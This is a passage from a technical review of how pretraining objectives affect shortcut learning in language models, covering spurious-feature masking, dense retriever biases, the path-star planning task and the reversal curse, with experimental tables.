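This holds because, once $\Pi$ is known, the actual word is just a random draw from it, and the rest of the context says nothing more about which word came up. The label depends only on the context, so the word can't add anything about the label that $\Pi$ lacks. (The printed proof mixes up the two features in one step, but the theorem is correct.)

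Suppose half of all comments are hateful, and a word for a minority group appears in 80% of the hateful ones and 20% of the others. Guessing whether a comment is hateful from that word alone is right 80% of the time. If the rest of the comment shows whether it is hateful, a masked language model will predict the word with probability 0.8 in hateful comments and 0.2 in the others, so the label can be determined from the predicted probability every time.

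An informative feature is useful only if it is easy enough to learn. Chiang's second theorem shows that a simple linear classifier can learn from $\Pi$ about as fast as another classifier can learn from the word, with the error in both cases shrinking in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. The theorem shows that such a method exists, but it doesn't show that a neural network trained in the usual way will find it.

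In a small simulation, a two-layer network needed 1,953 training steps to overcome a spurious feature that matched the label 96% of the time, but 857 if it was first pretrained to predict that feature from the other features. When the feature carried no information about the label, this pretraining made no difference (392 steps against 407).

Chiang then pretrained BERT-style models on the training texts of two real tasks. One was detecting hate speech, where words such as "gay" or "black" can mislead a classifier. The other was finding names of people, places and organizations, where a model can memorize the names instead of using the context. The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows of the table, where both models had the same number of masked words but one never had to predict a spurious word.

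| Masked pretraining | Finding familiar names (F1) | Finding unfamiliar names (F1) | Harmless comments mentioning a minority, wrongly flagged | Accuracy on all comments mentioning a minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.7 | 46.3% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary random masking | 74.2 | 56.5 | 25.1% | 75.8% |
| Slightly fewer words masked, at random | 72.7 | 56.5 | 25.7% | 75.8% |
| Spurious words never masked | 72.9 | 53.2 | 32.5% | 73.7% |
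| Spurious words replaced by a blank | 69.8 | 56.7 | 21.7% | 77.3% |

Having to predict the spurious words improved results on unfamiliar names by 3.3 points and reduced false alarms by 6.8 points, as the theory suggests. But most of the benefit of pretraining remained even when the model never had to predict these words, with false alarms falling from 46.3% to 32.5%.

The fall in false alarms also overstates the improvement. Ordinary masking nearly halved false alarms but raised accuracy on the same comments by only one point. Unless almost all of those comments were hateful, the model must also have missed more hateful comments. The two-point accuracy gap between the third and fourth rows is better evidence, though it is small.

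Chiang acknowledges two gaps between the theory and normal practice. First, in the theory, a classifier receives the predicted probabilities, whereas developers fine-tune the whole network on text with nothing hidden. Chiang can only conjecture that the network's output still contains the same information. Second, the model also predicts every other word in the text, and some of those predictions may depend on the spurious word and be more useful for the task, which would bring the shortcut back.

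Another problem is that $\Pi$ can itself be a shortcut. The context of a harmless sentence about a Pride parade makes the word "gay" likely, so a classifier that relies on $\Pi$ might still flag the sentence. The theorem guarantees that $\Pi$ is informative on data like the training data, but the spurious word is informative there too.

### Retrieval encoders that match names instead of answers

Search systems often use a dense retriever, an encoder that ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Developers usually train these encoders contrastively, to match a question with a passage that answers it or to match two pieces of the same document.

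In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several such encoders with 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. For each test, they built two versions of a document that differed in one respect. The encoders consistently preferred versions that were shorter, put the relevant sentence at the start, or repeated the name in the question. They also preferred versions that spelled the name exactly as the question did.

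The researchers then tested these preferences together. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and added a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. The other named the publisher in a sentence with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The original Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled questions, ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of cases. The best model, ReasonIR-8B, did so in 8.0%. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, the retrievers ranked that document higher every time, and chat models that received it answered less accurately than with no document.

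The test is deliberately extreme. Eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer are about something else, so a low score is partly reasonable. The separate test of whether the answer raises a document's score is fairer, because the two documents differ only in their first sentence. In that test, the Dragon encoders usually scored the document with the answer higher, while the original Contriever tended to score it lower.

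Contriever's training makes this result unsurprising. Its matching pairs are two pieces of the same document, which often share names, while the negatives in the batch come from other documents, which mostly don't contain those names. Matching names is therefore nearly enough to lower the InfoNCE loss, and since neither piece is a question, the encoder isn't trained to match questions with answers. Training on real questions helps, but if a question asks who publishes a game, a random passage from the batch will rarely mention that game. Matching the name would no longer be enough if the negatives included passages about the game that don't say who publishes it.

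The preference for short documents may have more to do with the encoder's design. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text dilutes the relevant sentence when an encoder compresses a whole document into one vector. That can't be the only cause, because ColBERT keeps a vector for every token and still scored only 7.6% on the combined test. Fayyaz and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train matched encoders with other objectives, so the contrastive explanation is plausible but not established.

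The preference for early text is better understood, because Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed one model through its training. They first trained it to fill in masked spans in web documents, then contrastively on pairs of random pieces from the same document, and finally on search questions from MS MARCO. After each of the first two stages, they split documents into ten equal slices and compared each slice's vector with the whole document's. After masked training, all ten slices matched about equally well. After contrastive training, the first slice matched best, and the match weakened with each later slice. The MS MARCO stage, where the relevant passage usually comes early, made the bias worse.

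The random pieces came equally often from every part of the document, so the bias didn't come directly from the positions of the matching text. Coelho and colleagues suggest that web pages tend to put their most representative text first. If so, the opening is usually enough to identify the document within a batch, as the opening sentence was for Long-CLIP. But a model trained only to fill in blanks hasn't been trained to summarize a document in one vector, so its similar results across positions may show only that the vector wasn't yet useful.

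Training data can push the bias in any direction. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, wrote questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned eight pretrained models on about 41,000 of them, always with InfoNCE. Every model came to do best on the part of the document that its training questions had asked about. They measured the bias as

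$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{score at the worst position}}{\text{score at the best position}}.$$

GPT-2's bias was 0.592 after training on beginnings alone and 0.080 after training on an even mixture. Across the models, the even mixture cut the bias by 56% to 87%.

Among the eight models, the masked ones slightly favoured the beginning of a text before fine-tuning and the next-token ones slightly favoured the end, but the fine-tuning data mostly overrode this. So for position bias, the contrastive loss allows the shortcut, and the data determine which position the model favours. Yu and colleagues used no other loss, so they can't say whether a different one would have made the models less sensitive to the skewed data.

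### Masked and next-token pretraining on the same data

Two groups have compared masked and next-token pretraining in closely controlled experiments. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained models of 210 million to one billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. They fine-tuned each on twelve datasets, with five random seeds and six learning rates. The table gives scores for the largest models, with 40% of tokens masked during masked pretraining.

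| Task | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Finding names (CoNLL) | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Retrieval (MS MARCO) | 91.5 | 90.9 |

The pretraining objective may not explain all of the large gap on MNLI. The researchers let the next-token model use later tokens only once fine-tuning began, and it then had at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, about 8% of MNLI, to adapt. Its MNLI score was also lower at one billion parameters than at 210 million (71.9% against 74.6%), which looks more like trouble adapting than a lack of knowledge.

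Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, found a much smaller gap between masked and next-token models. They trained pairs of Ettin models, one of each kind, with the same data, architecture and training recipe. The models range from 17 million to one billion parameters and were trained on up to two trillion tokens. At 400 million parameters, the masked model scored 91.3% on MNLI and the next-token model 88.2%. A masked model with only 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, higher than the 400-million-parameter next-token model. The next-token models did better on most text-generation tasks. The two research groups disagree about whether a next-token model can catch up through further masked training.

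Neither comparison measures shortcuts, since a model can do well on MNLI by matching words, as BERT did.

The closest thing to a bias test is Weller and colleagues' experiment with WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. They had each model choose a pronoun and counted how often it was male, female or neutral. Both masked and next-token models favoured male pronouns, the next-token models slightly more, and the masked models chose neutral ones much more often. The two objectives can therefore lead to different pronoun choices on the same data. But the masked models chose by filling in a blank and the next-token models by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which may account for some of the difference. The count also doesn't show whether a model uses occupation as a shortcut to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

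The missing experiment is to fine-tune such matched models on MNLI and test them on HANS. Both groups have released their models, so it would take fairly little compute. Tu and colleagues' results suggest training for at least ten passes through the data and varying the number of counterexamples. They also suggest comparing models with similar MNLI scores, since models that score higher on MNLI tend to do better on HANS. An encoder pretrained contrastively on the same text would extend the comparison to a third objective.

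Such models could also test Chiang's argument. A next-token model has no context for the first word of a text, so its prediction there is always the same and contains no information about the label. If the argument is right, masked pretraining should protect a classifier better than next-token pretraining against spurious words near the start of a text, and this advantage should shrink for words nearer the end.

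## Next-token prediction on a path-finding task

Teacher forcing gives a next-token model the true earlier tokens throughout training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle in which seeing these tokens keeps a model from learning the task at all.

The puzzle, called path-star, is a graph in which several arms of equal length lead away from one start node. The model has to write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. Here is an example with five arms:

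- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 5
- 17 → 90 → 31 → 76 → 24
- 17 → 3 → 58 → 12 → 69
- 17 → 81 → 27 → 44 → 96
- 17 → 55 → 70 → 19 → 38

The model's prompt lists the 20 edges in random order rather than arm by arm, perhaps beginning "63→5, 17→3, 31→76", and then gives the start, 17, and the goal, 24. The hard part is choosing 90 as the first step, because 17 has five neighbours and only the far end of each arm shows which one is right. Working backward is easy, because only one edge ends in 24, and it comes from 76. Two more lookups lead to 31 and then 90.

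### How teacher forcing opens the shortcut

The table shows what the model needs during training to predict each node on the path to 24.

| Node to predict | True path so far | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 17 | Three lookups backward from 24 |
| 31 | 17, 90 | The edge 90→31 |
| 76 | 17, 90, 31 | The edge 31→76 |
| 24 | 17, 90, 31, 76 | The edge 76→24, or copying the goal |

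Only node 90 requires planning. For every later node, the model can follow the only edge out of the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to each of the graph's 21 nodes. Each of the four nodes after the start then adds $\ln 21\approx3.04$ to the loss, or 12.2 in total. Once the model has learned the edge rule, three of these terms are close to zero. The term for node 90 is $\ln 5\approx1.61$, because the edge rule only narrows the choice to the five neighbours of 17. The model has therefore reduced its loss by about 87% without planning. Given the true earlier nodes, it now predicts 80% of the nodes correctly, but when it generates the path itself, it reaches the goal one time in five.

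The edge rule is correct, and a model that could choose 90 would use it for the rest of the path. But predicting 31 and 76 could have taught the model to work backward from 24, and once the edge rule predicts them, they produce almost no gradient. That leaves the loss on 90, which a partly correct plan doesn't reduce, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model must then search through whole combinations of operations. With ten candidate operations per step, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and a billion for nine. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

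### Hiding the true nodes and reversing the path

The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape until it got every training path right. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as guessing, which is right 20% of the time when the graph has five arms. The models were already guessing at the first node, so the failure didn't come from small errors accumulating as they wrote out the path.

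Bachmann and Nagarajan checked that the models used the edge rule by replacing the true first node with a random neighbour of the start. The models followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They then tried "teacherless" training, which replaces each true earlier node with a dummy symbol. The model must therefore predict the whole path from the prompt, much as Tschannen and colleagues' captioner predicted whole captions from the image. Most models couldn't even fit the training graphs this way, but on some easier graphs they solved the task, including predicting the first node. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backward.

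Another experiment kept teacher forcing but had the models write the path from the goal to the start. Each step then required only a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch succeeded. The loss was still ordinary next-token prediction, so the loss alone can't explain the failure.

### What makes the first node hard to learn

The edge rule doesn't block planning directly. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict only the first node, which makes the edge rule useless. They still failed in all 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five. The first node is hard to learn from a single target, and the later nodes no longer help the model learn it.

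The data format also matters. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and in order, and put the start and goal before the edge list, every run succeeded. But that format allows a shortcut, because the right first node always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the list. A later version removed this shortcut by mixing the arms' edges together while keeping each arm's edges in order, and models trained on next-token prediction could still solve the task. Order probably matters because a GPT-style model passes information only forward through the text. With randomly ordered edges, it needs one rule for connecting edges that come earlier and another for those that come later.

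Overfitting is a further obstacle. The node numbers are random, so a model sees nearly every training graph with only one goal and can memorize chance links between node numbers and answers. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. GPT-style models still failed, but a model trained to restore randomly hidden path nodes, in which every position could use information from every other, succeeded in at least 10 of 11 runs with two to five arms. The same masked training was much less reliable with a different architecture, so the objective alone doesn't explain the success. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports near-perfect accuracy on five arms for models that restore hidden tokens, while the accuracy of next-token prediction stayed at one in five.

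In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then got GPT-style models to solve the version with randomly ordered edges. Using new graphs throughout training prevented memorization, but ordinary teacher forcing still failed on a graph of nine nodes. Hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes made the task learnable. If 90 and 31 are hidden, the model can predict 76 with one lookup backward from 24, and if only 90 is hidden, it can predict 31 with two. These are shorter versions of the search for 90, so the model can learn that search in stages. Frydenlund argues that teacher forcing removes these stages by giving the model too much help. All the methods performed worse as the arms became longer or more numerous.

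Learning in stages also helps explain results that seem to conflict. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to predict only the first node, each on paths of a single length. Length here is the number of nodes after the start, so the example above has length four. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned paths of length three but not four, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. The smallest graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed had paths of length four, just past this limit. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Saparov and others, who trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long searches. Those models handled searches of at least 15 steps. A transformer can therefore carry out long searches, but it struggles to learn to do so from long examples alone.

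The failure comes mainly from how the supervision is spread over the tokens. Next-token prediction works when the path is written backward or the edges come in a helpful order, so the loss doesn't rule out planning. But teacher forcing is part of the standard objective, and with this data format it leaves one hard token and no easier ones that teach the search. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends much beyond tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

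### Changing the training sequences

If the problem is which tokens the model has to predict, developers can fix it by changing the training data. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but copied part of the path to an earlier position. In the example, the training sequence might become 17, an opening marker, 31, 76, a closing marker, and then 90, 31, 76, 24. The model has to predict the inserted 31 before it sees 90, so it can't use the edge 90→31. The inserted piece never includes 90, because that would let the model use the edge rule again.

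Researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 200,000 examples, a mix of altered and ordinary sequences. On paths of length four, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% with two arms, from 20% to 100% with five, and from 5% to 100% with twenty. The models wrote the path directly, without first writing an inserted piece.

On graphs with two arms of length nine, accuracy stayed near 50% when the model wrote the path normally. It reached 91% when the model first wrote a piece of the path for itself, if the pieces inserted during training had varied. With a fixed choice of piece, it reached only 57%. The method also helped models trace an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph, raising accuracy on the largest graphs from 27% to 48%.

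Someone still has to decide where to insert text and what to copy. This is easy in path-star because the hard choice always comes right after the start. For ordinary text, Thankaraj and colleagues suggest choosing both at random.

### Predicting several tokens or the next internal state

Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead. The model gets extra output heads and predicts the next $k$ tokens from each position:

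$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

With $k=4$, the model has to predict 90, 31, 76 and 24 from the position of 17, before it sees any of them in the answer. It can copy 24 from the prompt, find 76 with one lookup and 31 with two, so it again has easier stages to learn from. After training, it can run without the extra heads and write one token at a time.

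Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found multi-token prediction consistently better than next-token prediction. On graphs with two arms of length four, models with 16 million parameters and 500,000 training graphs reached 100% accuracy when trained to predict the next two tokens, but stayed at 50% with next-token prediction. The researchers also tried a binary tree, where the path forks at every node and the edge rule fails. Next-token models improved with more data on this task, but multi-token models still did better in most settings.

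The gain depended heavily on the task. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

Huang and colleagues also prove that multi-token training produces a backward search in a much simpler setting, a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two arms of length two. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start. The loss on the second predicted token, which is the goal, trains the first layer directly, and that layer learns to attend to the goal in the prompt. The second layer then learns to find the edge that ends in the goal. With next-token loss alone, the gradient reaches the first layer through an untrained second layer and pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal.

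The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, and it covers only a single lookup. Xu and colleagues exclude this case from their tests because it needs no lookahead. Attention in an eight-layer model trained on five arms showed a similar pattern, so the mechanism may well apply beyond the proof's setting.

Multi-token prediction has done worse in other tests. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens failed on graphs with five arms of length four. Of the six objectives tested, only the one that trained the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. Frydenlund had also found that ranking future tokens made the task learnable.

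Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had the model predict its own internal state. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network $f$ that receives the transformer's current state $h_t$ and the next token, and must predict the transformer's next state. Leaving out a term that compares the two states' token predictions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NextLat}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\,\ell\big(f(h_t,x_{t+1}),\,h_{t+1}\big),$$

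where $\ell$ measures the distance between states and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The small network has no access to the edge list. The state at 17 therefore has to contain what follows 90, and, when the network predicts several steps in a row, what follows 31 as well. The state could store all five arms, but storing only the correct one takes less room, which presumably pushes the model toward planning.

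With 200,000 training graphs, NextLat scored close to 100% on graphs with two arms of length nine, five of length four and seven of length six. None of the multi-token methods in the comparison solved all three kinds. Huang and colleagues got better results from multi-token prediction, possibly because they used more than twice as many graphs and only two arms. Teoh and colleagues also point out that two of the competing methods had done better in their original papers, which used fewer node numbers and generated new graphs throughout training. The failures therefore don't show that predicting tokens can't teach planning.

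Training a model to predict further ahead can also create new shortcuts. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that neither route contained. Their remedy, like NextLat, trains the model's predictions to match its actual internal states along the route.

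### The cost to ordinary next-token prediction

An extra objective may make a model worse at predicting the next token, which matters more in a general-purpose model than in a puzzle solver. Teoh and colleagues measured this in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) measured it in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its method has the model predict its own internal states several tokens ahead from the current state alone, and adds at most 1% to the number of parameters.

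The table gives perplexity (a measure of next-token error; lower is better) and accuracy on Countdown. The "1.3B" columns come from the NextLat study and the "1.5B" columns from the LightMTP study.

| Objective | Perplexity per token, 1.3B | Countdown, 1.3B study | Perplexity per byte, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 10.52 | 33.1% | 1.683 | 46.4% |
| Multi-token, Meta's design | 11.00 | 57.3% | 1.712 | 58.1% |
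| Multi-token, Meta's design with simpler heads | – | – | 1.698 | 58.9% |
| Multi-token, DeepSeek's design | – | – | 1.762 | 55.1% |
| NextLat | 10.88 | 58.7% | – | – |
| LightMTP, single target | – | – | 1.684 | 56.7% |

(The perplexities are for models that looked two or four tokens ahead, and the Countdown scores for models trained on that task to look eight ahead. The two studies' Countdown scores aren't directly comparable.)

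NextLat raised perplexity by 3.4% and multi-token prediction by 4.6%. The per-byte increases compound over a token, so they understate the change per token. If a token averages four bytes, the 1.7% increase for Meta's design comes to about 7% per token, and LightMTP's increase comes to about 0.2%. The multi-token models in the LightMTP study also trained on 12% to 21% more text, which should have helped them. The harm from multi-token prediction may shrink with scale, since Meta's design hurt models below roughly three billion parameters in the experiments that introduced it.

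The gains on general language tasks were small. NextLat averaged 59.2% over eight benchmarks, against 58.8% for next-token prediction. LightMTP scored 43.8% on grade-school mathematics by a lenient measure, against 42.0%, but this difference is within the variation between training runs.

In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) extended NextLat by adding a summary of several recent states and training the model to predict that summary further ahead. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, a test made up of 164 short programming problems, the hierarchical version solved 11.3%, NextLat 10.6%, multi-token prediction 9.2% and next-token prediction 8.8%. The hierarchical version's lead over NextLat is about one problem. The main results don't include the reduction in next-token accuracy.

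### Models that reason in text before answering

A model that can write out its reasoning can take several steps to find the first node. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward search, which is again the reversed path, before answering. The models solved paths of length 20 after only 20 training updates. A language model that reasons in text can therefore avoid the path-star failure if it has learned to start from the goal.

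Without written reasoning, even large models had trouble. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned paths of length five, only two nodes longer than the transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached length seven with reasoning off and a few solved examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a model was credited with a length if it did detectably better than chance with just one number of arms. Models trained on length five could sometimes solve paths of length eight, yet models trained directly on lengths six to eight learned nothing, so the main difficulty was again discovering the method.

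These limits can't be attributed to next-token pretraining in particular, because nobody has run the same test on models of that size pretrained with another objective. The training for the test also used only the first node as a target, without the other path nodes to help the models learn.

Ordinary text should make planning easier to learn than path-star does, because it contains plans of many lengths and writers often state a goal before the steps that lead to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories may still pose a similar problem, since a model can learn to predict the resolution from the backstory without learning to plan the backstory, but they did not test this. Teoh and colleagues found some related evidence in models trained on short children's stories. NextLat's internal states were better than an ordinary next-token model's for predicting words up to 20 tokens ahead,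 but this doesn't show that its stories were better planned.

Xu and colleagues think the limits they found may be good for safety. If models can't carry out long plans silently, they have to write them down, and people can check what they wrote. Objectives such as NextLat are meant to improve silent planning, so they could make that check less reliable if they work as well in large models as they do on small graphs.

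## Facts learned in one direction only

On the path-finding puzzle, teacher forcing gave the model an easy way to predict most of the path. With simple facts, next-token prediction fails for a plainer reason, which is that the model learns them in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the name came first in the training sentences, the model could often say who Daphne Barrington was, but it could not name the director of "A Journey Through Time". Accuracy was 50.0% for questions in the trained order and 0.0% for questions in the reverse order. When the description came first in training, accuracy was 96.7% in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse.

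The model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models, thirty paraphrases of each fact and extra facts stated in both orders made no difference. Yet models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt. The same problem seems to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

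The loss explains most of this. Let $A$ be the name and $B$ the description, and pretend that each is a single token. For the text "$A\,B$", next-token prediction minimizes

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(B\mid A).$$

When a left-to-right model trains on "$A\,B$", it predicts $A$ with nothing before it and then predicts $B$ from $A$. The loss has no term for predicting $A$ from $B$. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyze this case for a one-layer network in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Let $Y_{A,B}$ be how strongly seeing $B$ supports the answer $A$. Training on "$A\,B$" changes $Y_{B,A}$, but the gradient for $Y_{A,B}$ is exactly zero. If both start at zero, the probability of $B$ given $A$ approaches one, while the probability of $A$ given $B$ stays at one divided by the vocabulary size.

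The weights still contain the fact. Someone could use Bayes' rule to find the director by scoring each known name followed by the description, much as a generative classifier tries every label. That takes one run per name, and the model does nothing like it when it answers the question.

Models fail at reversed questions mainly because of the order of the names, not because they don't understand inverse relations such as "father" and "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. After reading that $A$ is the father of $B$, the models could name $A$'s son with over 95% accuracy in the best case, although no sentence had called $B$ the son of $A$. That question requires the inverse relation but still goes from $A$ to $B$. Accuracy was far lower when the question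 gave $B$ and asked for $A$. The gap was about as large for relations like "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn.

### Training on every order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. A model of text assigns a probability to a whole sequence, and the chain rule lets it compute that probability in any order. For a sequence of $D$ tokens and any ordering $\sigma$ of them,

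$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)}).$$

A perfect model gives the same result for all $D!$ such orders. With two tokens, $p(A)\,p(B\mid A)$ must equal $p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$. But training a network on the first product doesn't teach it the factors of the second.

The obvious remedy is to train on all orders. Kitouni and colleagues do this by hiding a random share of the tokens, drawn afresh between 0% and 100%, and having the model restore them. For two tokens, the average loss is

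$$-\tfrac12\big[\log p(A)+\log p(B)+\log p(A\mid B)+\log p(B\mid A)\big],$$

which includes the missing term.

The table gives accuracy in percent for this objective and three others on three tests. The first test used pairs of random token strings, the second used invented biographies in which the model had to link a full name with a birth date, and the third used Wikipedia passages. "Backward" questions ask for whichever item came first in the training text.

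| Test | Next-token | Next-token, with reversed copies | Masked, fixed rate | Masked, random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token strings, forward | 100 | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| Token strings, backward | 0 | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Biographies, forward | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| Biographies, backward | 0 | 0 | 8 | 68 |
| Wikipedia, forward | 14 | – | 3.4 | 11 |
| Wikipedia, backward | 4.3 | – | 2.7 | 7.9 |

(The fixed rate was 40% for the biographies and 15% for the other tests.)

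Reversed copies fail because they reverse the order of individual tokens. The model learns to write "Barrington Daphne" after a backward description, but the question gives the description in normal order and the answer must start with "Daphne". Reversing the order of whole names and phrases, while keeping the words within each in their original order, solves the token-string test completely, but someone has to mark where each name begins and ends.

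A fixed masking rate has a different weakness. It usually leaves part of a name visible, so the model can fill in the rest from that part, as BERT restored "igen" from the rest of "eigenvalue". If a name has three tokens, masking 15% of tokens at random hides the whole name about once in 300 times. With a random rate, the whole name is masked one time in four, although much of the description is often masked too. Models trained at a fixed rate are also poor at writing out complete answers, which is why they did badly in both directions.

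The comparison isolates the effect of the objective fairly well. The main runs used a different architecture for each objective, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when all the objectives used the same architecture. The benefit was much smaller on real text. On Wikipedia, random-rate masking raised backward accuracy by less than four points and lowered forward accuracy by three. This masking is also harder to learn. On the biographies, backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off.

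Changing the objective only during fine-tuning can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a fine-tuning method using context from both sides raised Llama's score on one reversal task by about 70 points.

### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. Its training is essentially random-rate masking, which should reduce the reversal curse, and it did when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and three next-token models on facts stated in one direction. On parent-to-child sentences, LLaDA scored 76.7% forward and 48.3% backward, and Dream scored 62.0% forward and 50.0% backward. Qwen 2.5, one of the next-token models, scored 89.9% forward and 0.5% backward. Across all five sets of facts, no next-token model exceeded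 15.9% backward.

These models also differ in pretraining data, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. The test limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for a reasoning model such as Qwen 3.5 to go through candidate names.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the masked objective alone can't explain the improvement. Masking the sentence "$A$ is $B$" can produce "[blank] is $B$", which teaches the model to predict $A$ when $B$ is on the right. In the question "$B$ is [blank]", $B$ is on the left, and nothing in the loss ensures that learning the first prediction will help with the second.

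Their explanation lies in how transformers handle position. In their one-layer model, a token $B$ at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of the answer $A$ at position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on where the two positions are. With relative position encodings, which most current language models use, $Y_{A,B}$ does not. A training step on "[blank] is $B$" therefore strengthens an association that "$B$ is [blank]" can use too. For the part of the network that stores what $B$ implies, the gradients of the two losses have the inner product

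$$\alpha^{\text{fwd}}\alpha^{\text{rev}}\,\langle p_{\text{fwd}}-e_A,\;p_{\text{rev}}-e_A\rangle>0,$$

where $p_{\text{fwd}}$ and $p_{\text{rev}}$ are the predicted distributions and $e_A$ puts all the probability on $A$. The product is positive because both differences are negative at $A$ and positive everywhere else. A small step that lowers one loss through these weights therefore lowers the other.

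To test this, they trained one-layer models on sequences containing a lowercase letter and, somewhere later, its capital, with placeholders everywhere else. The models then had to restore the lowercase letter when it came after the capital. They kept the masked objective and changed only the position encoding. The table shows scores for the reversed order; every model in it scored above 97% in the trained order.

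| Sequence length | Next-token | Masked, absolute positions | Masked, RoPE | Masked, ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

RoPE and ALiBi are relative encodings. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors, so reversing the order changes the attention weights somewhat, while ALiBi only adds a term that depends on distance. Absolute encodings add position to the token's vector, so what the model learns about $B$ at one position carries over less well to others.

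The effects of the objective and the architecture depend on each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result. The masked objective creates an association from $B$ to $A$, and the architecture determines how much of it carries over when positions change. Next-token prediction creates no such association, so switching to ALiBi should not help.

ALiBi earned its near-perfect score on a letter task that contains no relations, so a model can solve it by learning that two letters go together. A model with the same habit would wrongly infer "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations it may reverse. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this error using one-way chains from $A$ to $B$ to $C$. A model trained with random-rate masking never made it, while one trained to predict the next token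 on text with the entities crudely swapped made it 44% of the time.

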